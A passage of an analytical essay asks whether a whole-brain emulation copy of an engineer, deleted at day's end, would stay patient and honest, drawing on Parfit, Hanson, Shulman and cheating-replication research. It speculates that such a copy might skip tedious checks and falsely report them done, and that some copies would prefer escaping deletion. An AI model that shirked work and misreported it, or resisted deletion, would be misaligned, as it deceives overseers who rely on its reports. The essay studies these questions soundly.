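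There seems to be no study that compares statements by people who thought they were dying with statements by similar people who expected to recover, and that independently checks which statements were true. Such checks would be difficult in murder cases, where the victim's words often matter because nobody else saw what happened. Courts also had a reason besides reliability to keep the rule admitting dying statements as evidence, since a murderer would otherwise benefit from having killed the main witness. The rule's survival therefore doesn't show that these statements are reliable.

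The dying man has only hours left, and no court will punish him for perjury, so in those respects he resembles the copy more closely than anyone else discussed here. But Eyre and his contemporaries thought he did have a future self, who would soon face God. They expected him to be honest because God would know if he had lied and the consequences were so close. Judges did not expect the same honesty from a dying person who lacked this belief. In *R v Pike*, in 1829, the court refused to hear the dying words of a four-year-old girl because a child of that age could have no idea of a life after death.

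## Does a copy that will be deleted have a future self?

The copy has a more ordinary candidate for a future self than the dying man in Eyre's courtroom, who expected to meet God. The engineer it was copied from will still be alive after the operators delete it. She has the same childhood, training and temper as the copy, but she will remember nothing of its day at work. Whether she counts as its future self depends on what a future self has to be. Parfit invented a very similar case.

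### A replica on Mars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter. Later he tries a newer scanner, which does not destroy his body, so he can talk to his replica over an intercom. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, because the man on Earth is on a short branch while the main line of his life continues on Mars.

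The replica promises to love Parfit's wife, care for his children and finish his book. The replica has all of Parfit's drafts and intentions, so he can finish it as well as Parfit could. Parfit, who is dying, finds this only a little consoling, because he will still soon lose consciousness forever.

Parfit then argued that the dying man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. Suppose that the first scanner preserved everything that matters, although it destroyed the traveller's body. The man who steps out on Mars is the same in both stories. It would be odd if the second traveller lost everything important merely because his old body lasted a few days longer.

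One difference is that the replica will never remember those last few days. Parfit answered this by comparing it to the effect of a sleeping pill he had actually taken. A person who takes it stays awake for an hour, but the next morning remembers nothing of the second half of that hour. During that half hour he is on a branch line too, yet few people would say that somebody dies when it ends. If he solves a problem that has been worrying him during that time, he has to leave himself a letter, because he won't remember what he decided. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor.

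The dying man could accept all this about the pill and still object that he will lose everything he cares about, because he won't see his wife again, even though she will have a husband. He can say this without believing in a soul. In *Personal Survival and Swimming Against the Cultural Currents*, a Fight Aging! blogger identifies himself with one "lump of flesh", which slowly sheds and rebuilds its cells, and says that a copy of his mind running in software "is not me". On that view, the man on Earth dies and a new man on Mars takes his place in the family.

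The replica's promises also give little support to Parfit's view. A devoted brother could raise the children and a good co-author could finish the book, and the dying man would be glad of both without thinking he had survived. The philosopher Peter Unger suggested asking whether a person would accept some pain now to spare a later person much worse pain. This shows where the two sides disagree but doesn't settle the matter. Parfit could accept the pain for his own sake, and his critics might accept it too, but only out of kindness.

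### The engineer at home

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) distinguishes a person's "copy-descendants" from her "copy-siblings", who come from the same ancestor. After the scan, the engineer at home is the copy's sibling.

That matters because the links Parfit counted normally run forwards in time. If the engineer decides in March to repaint her kitchen and does it in June, her decision helps cause the repainting. The copy also wants to repaint the kitchen, but its wish has no effect on hers. The two wishes match because they came from the same source. Nothing the copy learns, decides or regrets during its eight hours will affect her unless someone tells her about it.

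The man on Earth has the same relation to his replica once the scan is done, and Parfit didn't think this made the replica's survival much less valuable to the man. Parfit could say the same about the copy with more confidence, because the copy has only eight hours of separate life, while the man has a few days. If the engineer is forty, those eight hours are about one part in 44,000 of the life the copy remembers. Deleting the copy is therefore a very small loss when measured by the memory and character that will disappear.

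Deletion removes only a small part of a forty-year life, but that looks less reassuring to the copy in its sixth hour. It is living through the part that will be lost, including whatever it cares about that afternoon. Suppose it has finally seen how to forgive the engineer's father. After the deletion, the engineer will go on resenting him, and nobody will know that she was eight hours away from stopping.

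A longer run would make the answer "she is my future self" harder to believe. After ten years, a copy would have its own friends and opinions, and the engineer at home would have changed in other ways. Parfit could allow for this, since he treats connectedness as a matter of degree. In the Fight Aging! blogger's view, the length of the run makes no difference, because the copy was never the engineer and remembers a childhood that happened to somebody else.

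### Three ways to end the day

If the company never contacts the engineer, the copy is deleted at the end of its day without leaving any trace in her life, and the two share only a past.

Suppose instead that the company sends her the report. In it, the copy concludes that the design is sound except for one joint, and adds a note suggesting that she look at a similar joint in a bridge she built six years ago. This resembles the letter under Parfit's razor. She will not remember writing the note, but she may well act on it, and then the copy's intention will have led to something she does. A colleague could send her the same note, but she knows exactly what training and habits lie behind the copy's. The note still carries over only what the copy thought to write down, and probably nothing of how the day felt.

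In the third version, technicians add the copy's memories to hers, and she wakes up remembering both a Tuesday at home and a Tuesday spent checking a footbridge. Almost all the links Parfit cared about would then run from the copy to her. The end of the copy's run would be much like falling asleep, and a copy that expected this would have good reason to call her its future self.

Merging would be much harder than copying, which requires no understanding of how a brain stores a memory. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected people to merge distinct copies only after they had learned much more about how the brain is organised, and he thought this might end the era he was describing. Even so, he was writing about minds that were already software, whereas here technicians would have to write the copy's day into the engineer's living brain.

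If the company could give the engineer one copy's memories, it might want to give her the memories of a thousand. She would wake up with 8,000 hours of new memories, about four years of full working days, nearly all spent on load calculations. Each copy would have a future self who remembered its day, but that woman might not have much in common with the engineer who went home after the scan.

### Robin Hanson's forgotten party

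The economist Robin Hanson has written about deleted copies since a 1994 essay in which he imagined people making copies of themselves as a gamble. A copy might earn a great deal, but would more likely fail, run out of money and lose the computer it ran on. He thought many people would decline because they dislike the prospect of such a "death". Others would consider it not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the copy was made. He expected the second attitude to prevail, because people who hold it would make more copies of themselves.

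Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated people, or "ems", in which employers train one em for a job and copy it a million times. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex, Hanson argues that many short-lived copies, called "spurs", would last about an hour. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so people need a break every hour or two. Deleting a tired copy and starting a fresh one would be cheaper than letting it rest. In Alexander's example, a hospital copies a surgeon after one good night's sleep, deletes the copy when it tires, and starts another rested copy for the next operation.

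Alexander reports that Hanson expects ems to be unusually relaxed about being deleted. To a spur with a thousand living copies, deletion might feel like handing the work back to another version of itself.

Hanson returned to the party example in a 2016 post, *Is Forgotten Party Death?*. A blogger reworked his cases in a reply on Nintil. In one, a person goes to a party and forgets it because of drink or a pill, and in another the person is an em. The blogger argued that there are good reasons to reject Hanson's argument even if we accept his view of personal identity.

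One weakness of the comparison is that a forgotten evening usually still affects the drunk man. He may wake with a headache or a bruise, he may have made a friend, and his mood and habits may have shifted slightly. The copy's day, by contrast, has no effect on the engineer unless she sees the report. The man also wakes in the same body, so anyone who thinks that survival depends on the body will find the comparison useless.

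In Fight Aging!'s *The Slow Death of the Self*, a blogger finds that little remains of his younger selves except a few strong memories, and asks whether those individuals are dead. A reader who shares his unease might agree with Hanson that deletion is like forgetting, but conclude that forgetting is worse than we thought.

Hanson observed that people who discuss ems usually ask whether an em is conscious and whether "it" is "me". Much of his prediction doesn't depend on the answers, because it concerns what ems will *believe*, as Alexander points out in the review. Some people will take the relaxed view, rightly or wrongly, and they will be the ones who volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind".

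The same point limits what we can infer about the copy from the prediction. Suppose one engineer in a thousand is at ease with deletion, and an employer finds her and copies her a million times. Almost every emulated engineer will then be at ease with deletion, though human engineers' feelings about it haven't changed. But a company that scans the first competent engineer who agrees will probably get one of the 999 who are not at ease with it.

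Asking a person to consent before she is copied helps less than it seems. She consents knowing that the original will go home that evening. The copy remembers consenting, but it is the one that will be deleted at the end of the day, and it may have changed its mind by then.

### Copies who accept deletion for the lineage

Shulman describes a similar practice for different reasons. An employer could save an emulated person when she is most alert, copy that state for each short task, and delete each copy as soon as it finishes. He guesses that this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour, though it would require enormous numbers of deletions. It would also keep the workers' loyalties fixed, since copies who consent to deletion after a limited time don't have long enough to change their values. He calls a group whose members will sacrifice themselves like this a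 superorganism, and writes that ordinary self-concerned copies "would prefer to escape".

He thinks several combinations of beliefs and values could make a copy willing to be deleted. It might hold a broad view of survival, like Parfit's, and see deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. Or it might believe that it really will die and accept this for a cause, as in his example of a soldier willing to die for her country. She might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies remained to carry on her projects and commitments.

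A copy with the soldier's outlook doesn't need a future self. It could score at the bottom of a scale of felt connection and still accept deletion calmly, because the engineer, or the bridge, will be all right. The copy with the broad view is calm because it doesn't expect to lose much, though an employer watching both copies at five o'clock might see no difference.

Soldiers who are willing to die for their country might not be willing to die for office work, such as a structural survey, and Shulman offers no evidence about how many people would be. He suggests that employers could strengthen this willingness by trying different kinds of training on many copies and keeping those that worked. Even a selfish person might approve, because if she expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, she has a reason to want them to care about each other.

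Hanson's essay contains a reason to expect the opposite. He thought that some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly, and that someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them. He supported this by claiming, without citing a source, that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart. But the copy has little time to develop such a rivalry, and it will never meet the engineer.

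### How people judge duplicates

Shulman cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers as a sign that broad views of survival are common. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys the original body, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the traveller dies. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers also asked philosophers about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Just over half said this would be death, and a little over a quarter said it would be survival.

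Both questions are about people whose only successor comes later. Shulman acknowledges that the 2009 question was not about copy-siblings, so a philosopher could willingly step into the teletransporter and still think a copy dies when its operators delete it.

Sara Weaver and John Turri tested something closer to the copy's case in a series of experiments published in 2018. Ordinary people who read their stories consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once, though many philosophers assume that our ordinary idea of a person rules this out. If people do think this way, the engineer's friends might readily agree that she is both at home in the garden and inside the company's computer.

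They might still disagree about what happens at five o'clock. One could reason that nobody has died because she is still in the garden, while another could think that part of her has died. The participants were also judging characters in a story, and people may think differently when they are the one in the computer.

### What the copy believes and what it feels

Christiano and his critics have mostly argued about whether HCH would produce good answers, and little seems to have been published about the state of mind of the people in it. Christiano's definition partly avoids the problem, because the machine imitates Hugh, an ordinary man who can go home afterwards, and a perfect imitation of him would reason as if it could too. The problem arises in the version Yudkowsky recalls, if the people in it know they have only a day.

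A copy that will be deleted might believe one thing about its future self and feel another. When Parfit looked down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, he knew he was safe but felt afraid, and he thought he would feel a similar irrational fear if he were about to press the teletransporter's button. A copy could likewise accept all of his argument about the replica on Mars and still be terrified shortly before its deletion.

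The mismatch can also go the other way. Cold Takes' *What counts as death* suggests that people who are horrified by the idea that a new person replaces them at every moment try to be fully convinced of it for a week. The writer guesses that they would soon feel and act much as usual, because concern for their future selves would take the place of belief in a lasting self. This is close to Butler's prediction that no sane person would live differently because of such a theory. But the writer's view is only a guess, and it concerns people who have a successor at every moment, while the copy will have none at its last moment.

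The engineer may not be the copy's future self, but the copy may still feel that she is. It worries about her mortgage, and until it thinks about its situation it will probably plan her weekend as its own. Its considered opinion about identity might be a poor guide to what it feels. The Tibetan monastics denied having a lasting self but reported the most fear of losing it. The copy could feel strongly or weakly connected to the original whichever theory of identity is right, and nobody has measured this feeling in an emulated person.

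## What do the findings predict for the copy's patience and honesty?

A simple extrapolation from the findings predicts that the copy will be as impatient and dishonest as a person can be. People who feel distant from their future selves tend to be less patient and, in a few small studies, more dishonest. The copy has no future self after five o'clock, unless the engineer at home counts as one. If we set c to 0 in the simple model V = d × c × u, nothing that happens later matters to the copy, so we would expect it to skip the boring calculations and lie about them.

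The studies do not support that conclusion. Everyone in them had a future, and most of the studies compared different people, whereas the company needs to know how one person changes when she learns that her life will end at five o'clock.

### Off the end of the scale

A student who picks the pair of circles that overlap least feels quite unlike the woman she will be in ten years, but she will still wake up tomorrow. She can spend the money she cheated for, and she will face the consequences if somebody finds out.

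We can't extend the trend to the copy, because we don't know where the copy belongs on the circles scale. In the anagram task that Hershfield and colleagues used, each step up that scale went with a cheating score about 0.2 lower, where scores could run from 0 to 2. If the copy belongs one step below the bottom, it should score about 0.2 higher than the most distant student. But we could just as well place it ten steps below the bottom, or nowhere on the scale at all. The trend also comes from students who have futures, so we can't calculate from it how someone without one would behave.

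Few of the students were even at the bottom of the scale. For the lying game, the researchers recruited the "distant" group from students who had picked one of the three lowest pairs. Forty signed up, with an average score of 2.60 and a standard deviation of 0.63. Those figures are possible only if 27 picked the third pair, 10 the second and 3 the first. So at most three of the 13 distant students who played the game can have picked the first pair, in which the circles do not overlap.

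People who lack part of an ordinary future don't fit the simple prediction either. K.C. could not picture tomorrow, yet he chose to wait for money about as often as healthy people did.

### Whom to copy

A difference between people can point in the opposite direction from a change within one person. People who run regularly tend to have slower resting heart rates, but anyone's heart speeds up during a run. If the company had to choose between two engineers and knew nothing else about them, the anagram result would be a weak reason to copy the one who feels closer to her future self. But the company couldn't use that result to predict how the news of deletion would affect either of them.

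Hershfield and colleagues mention an explanation they did not test. People who are bad at imagining how others feel may also be bad at imagining how their later selves will feel, which would make them feel distant from those selves. They might also lie more easily because they have little sense of how a lie affects the person who believes it. If this is why people who feel distant from their future selves lie more, the news of deletion should be largely irrelevant, and a considerate engineer should remain considerate after learning that she is a copy with a day to live.

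The researchers also suggest that people may keep roughly the same rank order however far ahead they look. Someone who feels closer to her future self than her colleagues do to theirs when looking ten years ahead would also feel closer when looking twenty years ahead, although everyone's ratings fall. If copies kept their rank order too, the circles scale could help the company choose between candidates, even if deletion lowered every candidate's score by an unknown amount.

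Experiments are more useful to the company because they change something and measure the result, but the changes are small. Hershfield and colleagues' writing task produced a modest shift, which they describe as comparable to those from other exercises of this kind. Learning that it will be deleted might lower the copy's sense of connection much more than that, or not at all if the copy still feels that the engineer's life is its own.

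### Why people tell the truth when they could lie

Deletion removes some of an engineer's reasons for honesty and leaves others alone.

| Reason not to lie | Does it need a later self? | What remains for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment later | Yes | Nothing after five o'clock |
| Guilt later | Yes | A few hours of it at most |
| Reputation | Mostly | Concern for the engineer's good name, if the copy has any |
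| Discomfort at lying now | No | Probably all of it |
| Wanting to see oneself as honest now | Not obviously | Probably most of it |

The copy will never hear what people think of its report, but it may still mind that they will think less of the engineer. People often care what reputation they will have after death, though they don't expect to enjoy it.

The earlier in the day the copy does something wrong, the longer it has to feel guilty. If it skips a calculation at ten in the morning, it has seven hours to feel bad about it before it ends at five, but if it writes "I checked all forty" in its final report at ten to five, it has only ten minutes. The final report is also where it would lie. The company might do better to ask for a short report every hour, because the copy would then have the rest of the day to feel guilty about any lie it told in the morning.

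Many people feel discomfort when they choose to lie to someone's face, before they have thought about the consequences. An emulation that reproduces the engineer's internal causes should feel the same discomfort.

We can't tell from existing experiments how much of people's honesty comes from this discomfort and how much from fear of later guilt. Researchers can rule out punishment and most effects on reputation by making a task anonymous, but they can't rule out this fear, because participants still have a future in which they could feel guilty.

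### Does self-image keep people honest?

In 2013, Bryan, Adams and Monin published experiments in which people could claim money they were not owed. Participants asked not to *be a cheater* claimed less than those asked not to cheat. The wording did not change the money available or the chance of getting caught, so the researchers concluded that people wanted to avoid seeing themselves as cheaters.

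FORRT's replication atlas lists two replications of *When cheating would make you a cheater* and records both as successful. In 2018, Savir and Gamliel pooled five experiments of their own and found a small effect. In 2020, Guo and colleagues reproduced the original result in the first experiment of a study whose plan a journal had reviewed in advance. The atlas takes both outcomes from the papers' abstracts, not from a detailed check of the results. Still, most findings about the future self have a weaker replication record.

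It's less clear that the same motive would work on the copy. "Cheater" describes a lasting trait, and a person might not much mind being one for the last ten minutes of her life. But the copy remembers forty years as an honest engineer, and it may not want to end them with a lie. We can't tell from the experiments which of these considerations would matter more to it.

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) proposed the best-known theory of self-image and cheating, which is that people cheat for profit only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. If so, thinking about morality should make people cheat less. To test this, they asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The participants then had four minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a series of grids. Some kept their worksheets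 and reported how many grids they had solved, so they could lie. Among them, those who had listed books claimed 4.22 grids on average, compared with 2.77 for those who had listed Commandments. People who had to hand in their worksheets solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written.

In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 of them. Among students who could lie, those who had listed the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so a reduction anywhere near the original 1.45 is very unlikely.

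The new experiment also produced very little cheating. Among students who had listed books, those who could lie claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, and the difference was not significant. Because there was so little cheating to prevent, the result is strong evidence against the moral reminder as a practical tool but a weaker test of the theory behind it. The incentive to cheat was also tiny. Only two participants would receive the $10 per grid, so in a laboratory with 200 students each false claim was worth about 10 cents on average.

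Better evidence supports the broader observation that people often cheat less than they could. Verschuere and colleagues cite a study in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. The average report was 3.63. It would have been about 3.5 if everyone had been honest and 6 if everyone had claimed the maximum, so people took only about 5% of what they could have gained by lying. Self-image, discomfort at lying or fear of later guilt could explain that restraint. Self-image and discomfort at lying would still restrain the copy.

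### Which temptations grow and which shrink

A small formula can show how these reasons interact. It does not come from the literature, nobody has tested it, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

Pull to cheat = (g₀ − m₀) + c(g₁ − p₁)

Here g₀ is what the person immediately gains and m₀ is the discomfort she feels at the same time, including any damage to her self-image. Later she gains g₁ and suffers p₁ in punishment, guilt or lost reputation. As before, c is her tie to her later self. She is tempted when the total is above zero.

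| Act | g₀ | m₀ | g₁ | p₁ | Pull when c = 1 | Pull when c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzling from the company | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | +3 | −1 |
| Skipping tedious effort | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | −3 | +2 |

Embezzling brings a little excitement today and a lot of money later. In this example, an ordinary engineer is tempted because the later gain outweighs the later harm, but the copy isn't, since it will never spend the money. The copy is tempted to skip the last ten calculations, because it would get an hour's rest and be gone before anyone noticed. The ordinary engineer resists because she may have to answer for it.

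In this example, a weaker tie to the future makes a person less likely to steal but more likely to shirk and fake her work, so it doesn't make her more dishonest in general. As c falls, skipping effort becomes tempting below 0.4 and embezzling stops being tempting below 0.25, so a person between those values would be tempted by both.

Hershfield and colleagues' hypothesis covers only wrongdoing that brings a benefit in the present. Following Parfit, they even raise the possibility that people who feel closely tied to their later selves might sometimes hoard shared resources for those selves, which would be a mild version of the embezzler's case.

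The formula also suggests that the cheating experiments used the wrong reward for testing the copy. Students cheated on the anagrams for up to $4, which they could take home and spend, but the copy has no use for cash. A better test would offer it rest, relief from boredom, or an hour to think about something it cares about.

The predictions change if the copy regards the engineer as its future self. Suppose it can send her the stolen money, she will get the blame for any shoddy work, and its tie to her is 0.8. Embezzling then has a pull of +2.2 and skipping effort a pull of −2. This copy would be about as tempted to steal, and about as reluctant to shirk, as an ordinary employee. Its tie to her might therefore help the company when it is checking a bridge, but be a risk if it has access to the accounts.

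When c is 0, the copy cheats if g₀ is larger than m₀. If skipping the work also requires a false report, the lie adds to the discomfort. Adding 1 reduces the pull from +2 to +1, so the copy still cheats, but adding 3 reduces it to −1, so the copy does the work. The prediction would then depend mostly on how much the engineer minds lying when nobody will ever know, which the circles scale does not measure.

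The discomfort might itself depend on the future, for example if people feel bad about lying partly because they expect to feel worse tonight. If so, m₀ would also be smaller for the copy, and the formula would overestimate the copy's honesty.

### Patience on behalf of strangers

The relevant kind of patience for the copy is making an effort for the people who will cross the bridge. The engineer also has selfish reasons to make that effort.

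Suppose the engineer's boredom counts 8 units against doing the last hour of checking. Her concern for those people counts 5 in favor and the effect on her career counts 6, for a total of 11, so she does the work. The copy is just as bored and cares just as much about the people, but it has no career, so it has only 5 units in favor and stops. A different engineer, whose concern for strangers counts 9, would finish the job even without a career at stake. An employer who had only seen the two women at work would think them equally conscientious.

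The copy can become less diligent without caring any less about other people, because it loses only the selfish reasons to work that had reinforced its unselfish ones. How much this matters depends on the person, and years of habit may keep the copy working after those selfish reasons are gone.

We also shouldn't expect the copy to become more generous. In *Selfless giving*, expecting to change made people more generous only with money that belonged to their distant future selves, whereas the copy bears the burden of its efforts within the hour.

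The copy can still be patient within its day, but it will probably not put effort into anything that takes longer than that to become worthwhile. If a new method takes three hours to learn and saves one hour today, the copy has no reason of its own to learn it, much as the Huntington's carriers had less reason to go to college.

### A thousand copies of one engineer

A company worried about one careless copy could run a thousand copies and average their answers, but averaging removes only the mistakes that the copies don't share.

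Suppose each copy estimates the heaviest load the bridge can carry, and a typical estimate is 10 tonnes out. If r is the correlation between the copies' errors, the typical error of an average of n estimates is:

10 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

| Number of copies | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 7.1 |

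With a correlation of 0.5, the first few copies help a little and the last nine hundred hardly help at all. The 0.5 is invented, and nobody knows the real value. Correlation is also a problem for honesty. If each copy independently had a 20% chance of skipping the dull part, three copies would all skip it less than 1% of the time. If the engineer's character determines what they all do, all three would skip it 20% of the time.

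This is also why averages from psychology are a poor guide for the company. If a study found that news of deletion affects one engineer in ten, a firm with a thousand different engineers could expect it to affect about a hundred of them, but with a thousand copies of one engineer, there would be a one in ten chance that it affects the entire staff. The firm could reduce the risk by copying several people, although all the copies would still know that they had only a day.

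### When people stop believing in free will

The simple prediction assumes that people behave worse when they lose a belief that gave them a reason to behave well. Psychologists have tested a similar idea about belief in free will, and the results have given it little support.

In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had 30 people read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. In one, Crick argued that free will is an illusion. The other was about consciousness and did not mention free will. The participants then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who had read the argument against free will cheated about 0.88 standard deviations more. In a second experiment with 122 people, those who had read statements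 supporting determinism took more money for a test than the other groups did.

FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* lists three replications of the 2008 work, all as failures. In one, *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tested 621 people, some with an easier text and a better measure of belief. The argument against free will had no detectable effect on belief or cheating.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five studies for *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*. They could not weaken belief in free will in the first three. In the fifth, with 982 people, they weakened it slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations. Participants then reported their own scores on a 15-question test, which they could exaggerate. Those who had read a text against free will claimed 9.88 correct answers on average, and the others claimed 10.11.

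Schooler later co-wrote the largest review of this research, *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), which combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The texts and videos reduced belief in free will by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. Eight experiments measured cheating, with an average effect of 0.39 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.91). That effect shrank to zero when the researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn that eight experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable, and that a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't prove there is none.

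This history should also lower our confidence in Bartels and Urminsky's experiments on identity and patience, which likewise used short passages and small samples. Nobody has shown that those results are wrong, but the free-will results looked just as convincing before larger studies tested them.

It also suggests that the company can't make its copies conscientious by giving them a persuasive essay on why the engineer is their future self, because they might agree with the essay without changing how they work.

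The failed replications are a reason to doubt that an abstract belief will change the copy's conduct, but they are weak evidence about how a real deadline would affect it. A student who reads that free will is an illusion still has the same exams, friends and bank balance, whereas deletion at five o'clock changes almost everything the copy can hope for or fear.

### The predictions and how far to trust them

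The predictions below are inferences about a person nobody has created, so none of them has been tested. "High" confidence means that it would be surprising if the prediction were wrong.

| Prediction | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Having no later self does not by itself make the copy as impatient and dishonest as possible. | Some reasons for honesty and effort work at the moment of choice. K.C. chose patiently without picturing a future. | Fairly high |
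| The copy has little interest in theft or anything else that pays off later, unless it wants the engineer to benefit. | It cannot enjoy the gain itself. | Fairly high |
| It invests little in skills that pay off only after today. | The same reasoning, and the schooling of Huntington's carriers. | Fairly high |
| It skips tedious work and reports it as done more often than the engineer would. | The temptation formula, and small studies of people who feel distant from their future selves. | Low to moderate |
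| It is most tempted to lie at the end of the day. | It has less time left to feel guilty. No study has tested this. | Low to moderate |
| It works patiently for strangers if the engineer does so when she has nothing to gain. | Concern for others does not require a later self, but nobody has measured how much of people's diligence depends on it. | Moderate |
| Copies of an engineer who feels close to her future self are more honest than copies of one who does not. | The anagram study by Hershfield and colleagues, with 117 students and no direct replication. | Low |
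| Copies of the same engineer tend to fail in the same way. | They share a history, a character and a situation. The strength of the correlation is unknown. | High |
| Arguments about personal identity do little to change how the copy works. | The failed free-will replications, and the weak effects of exercises that strengthened felt connection. | Moderate |
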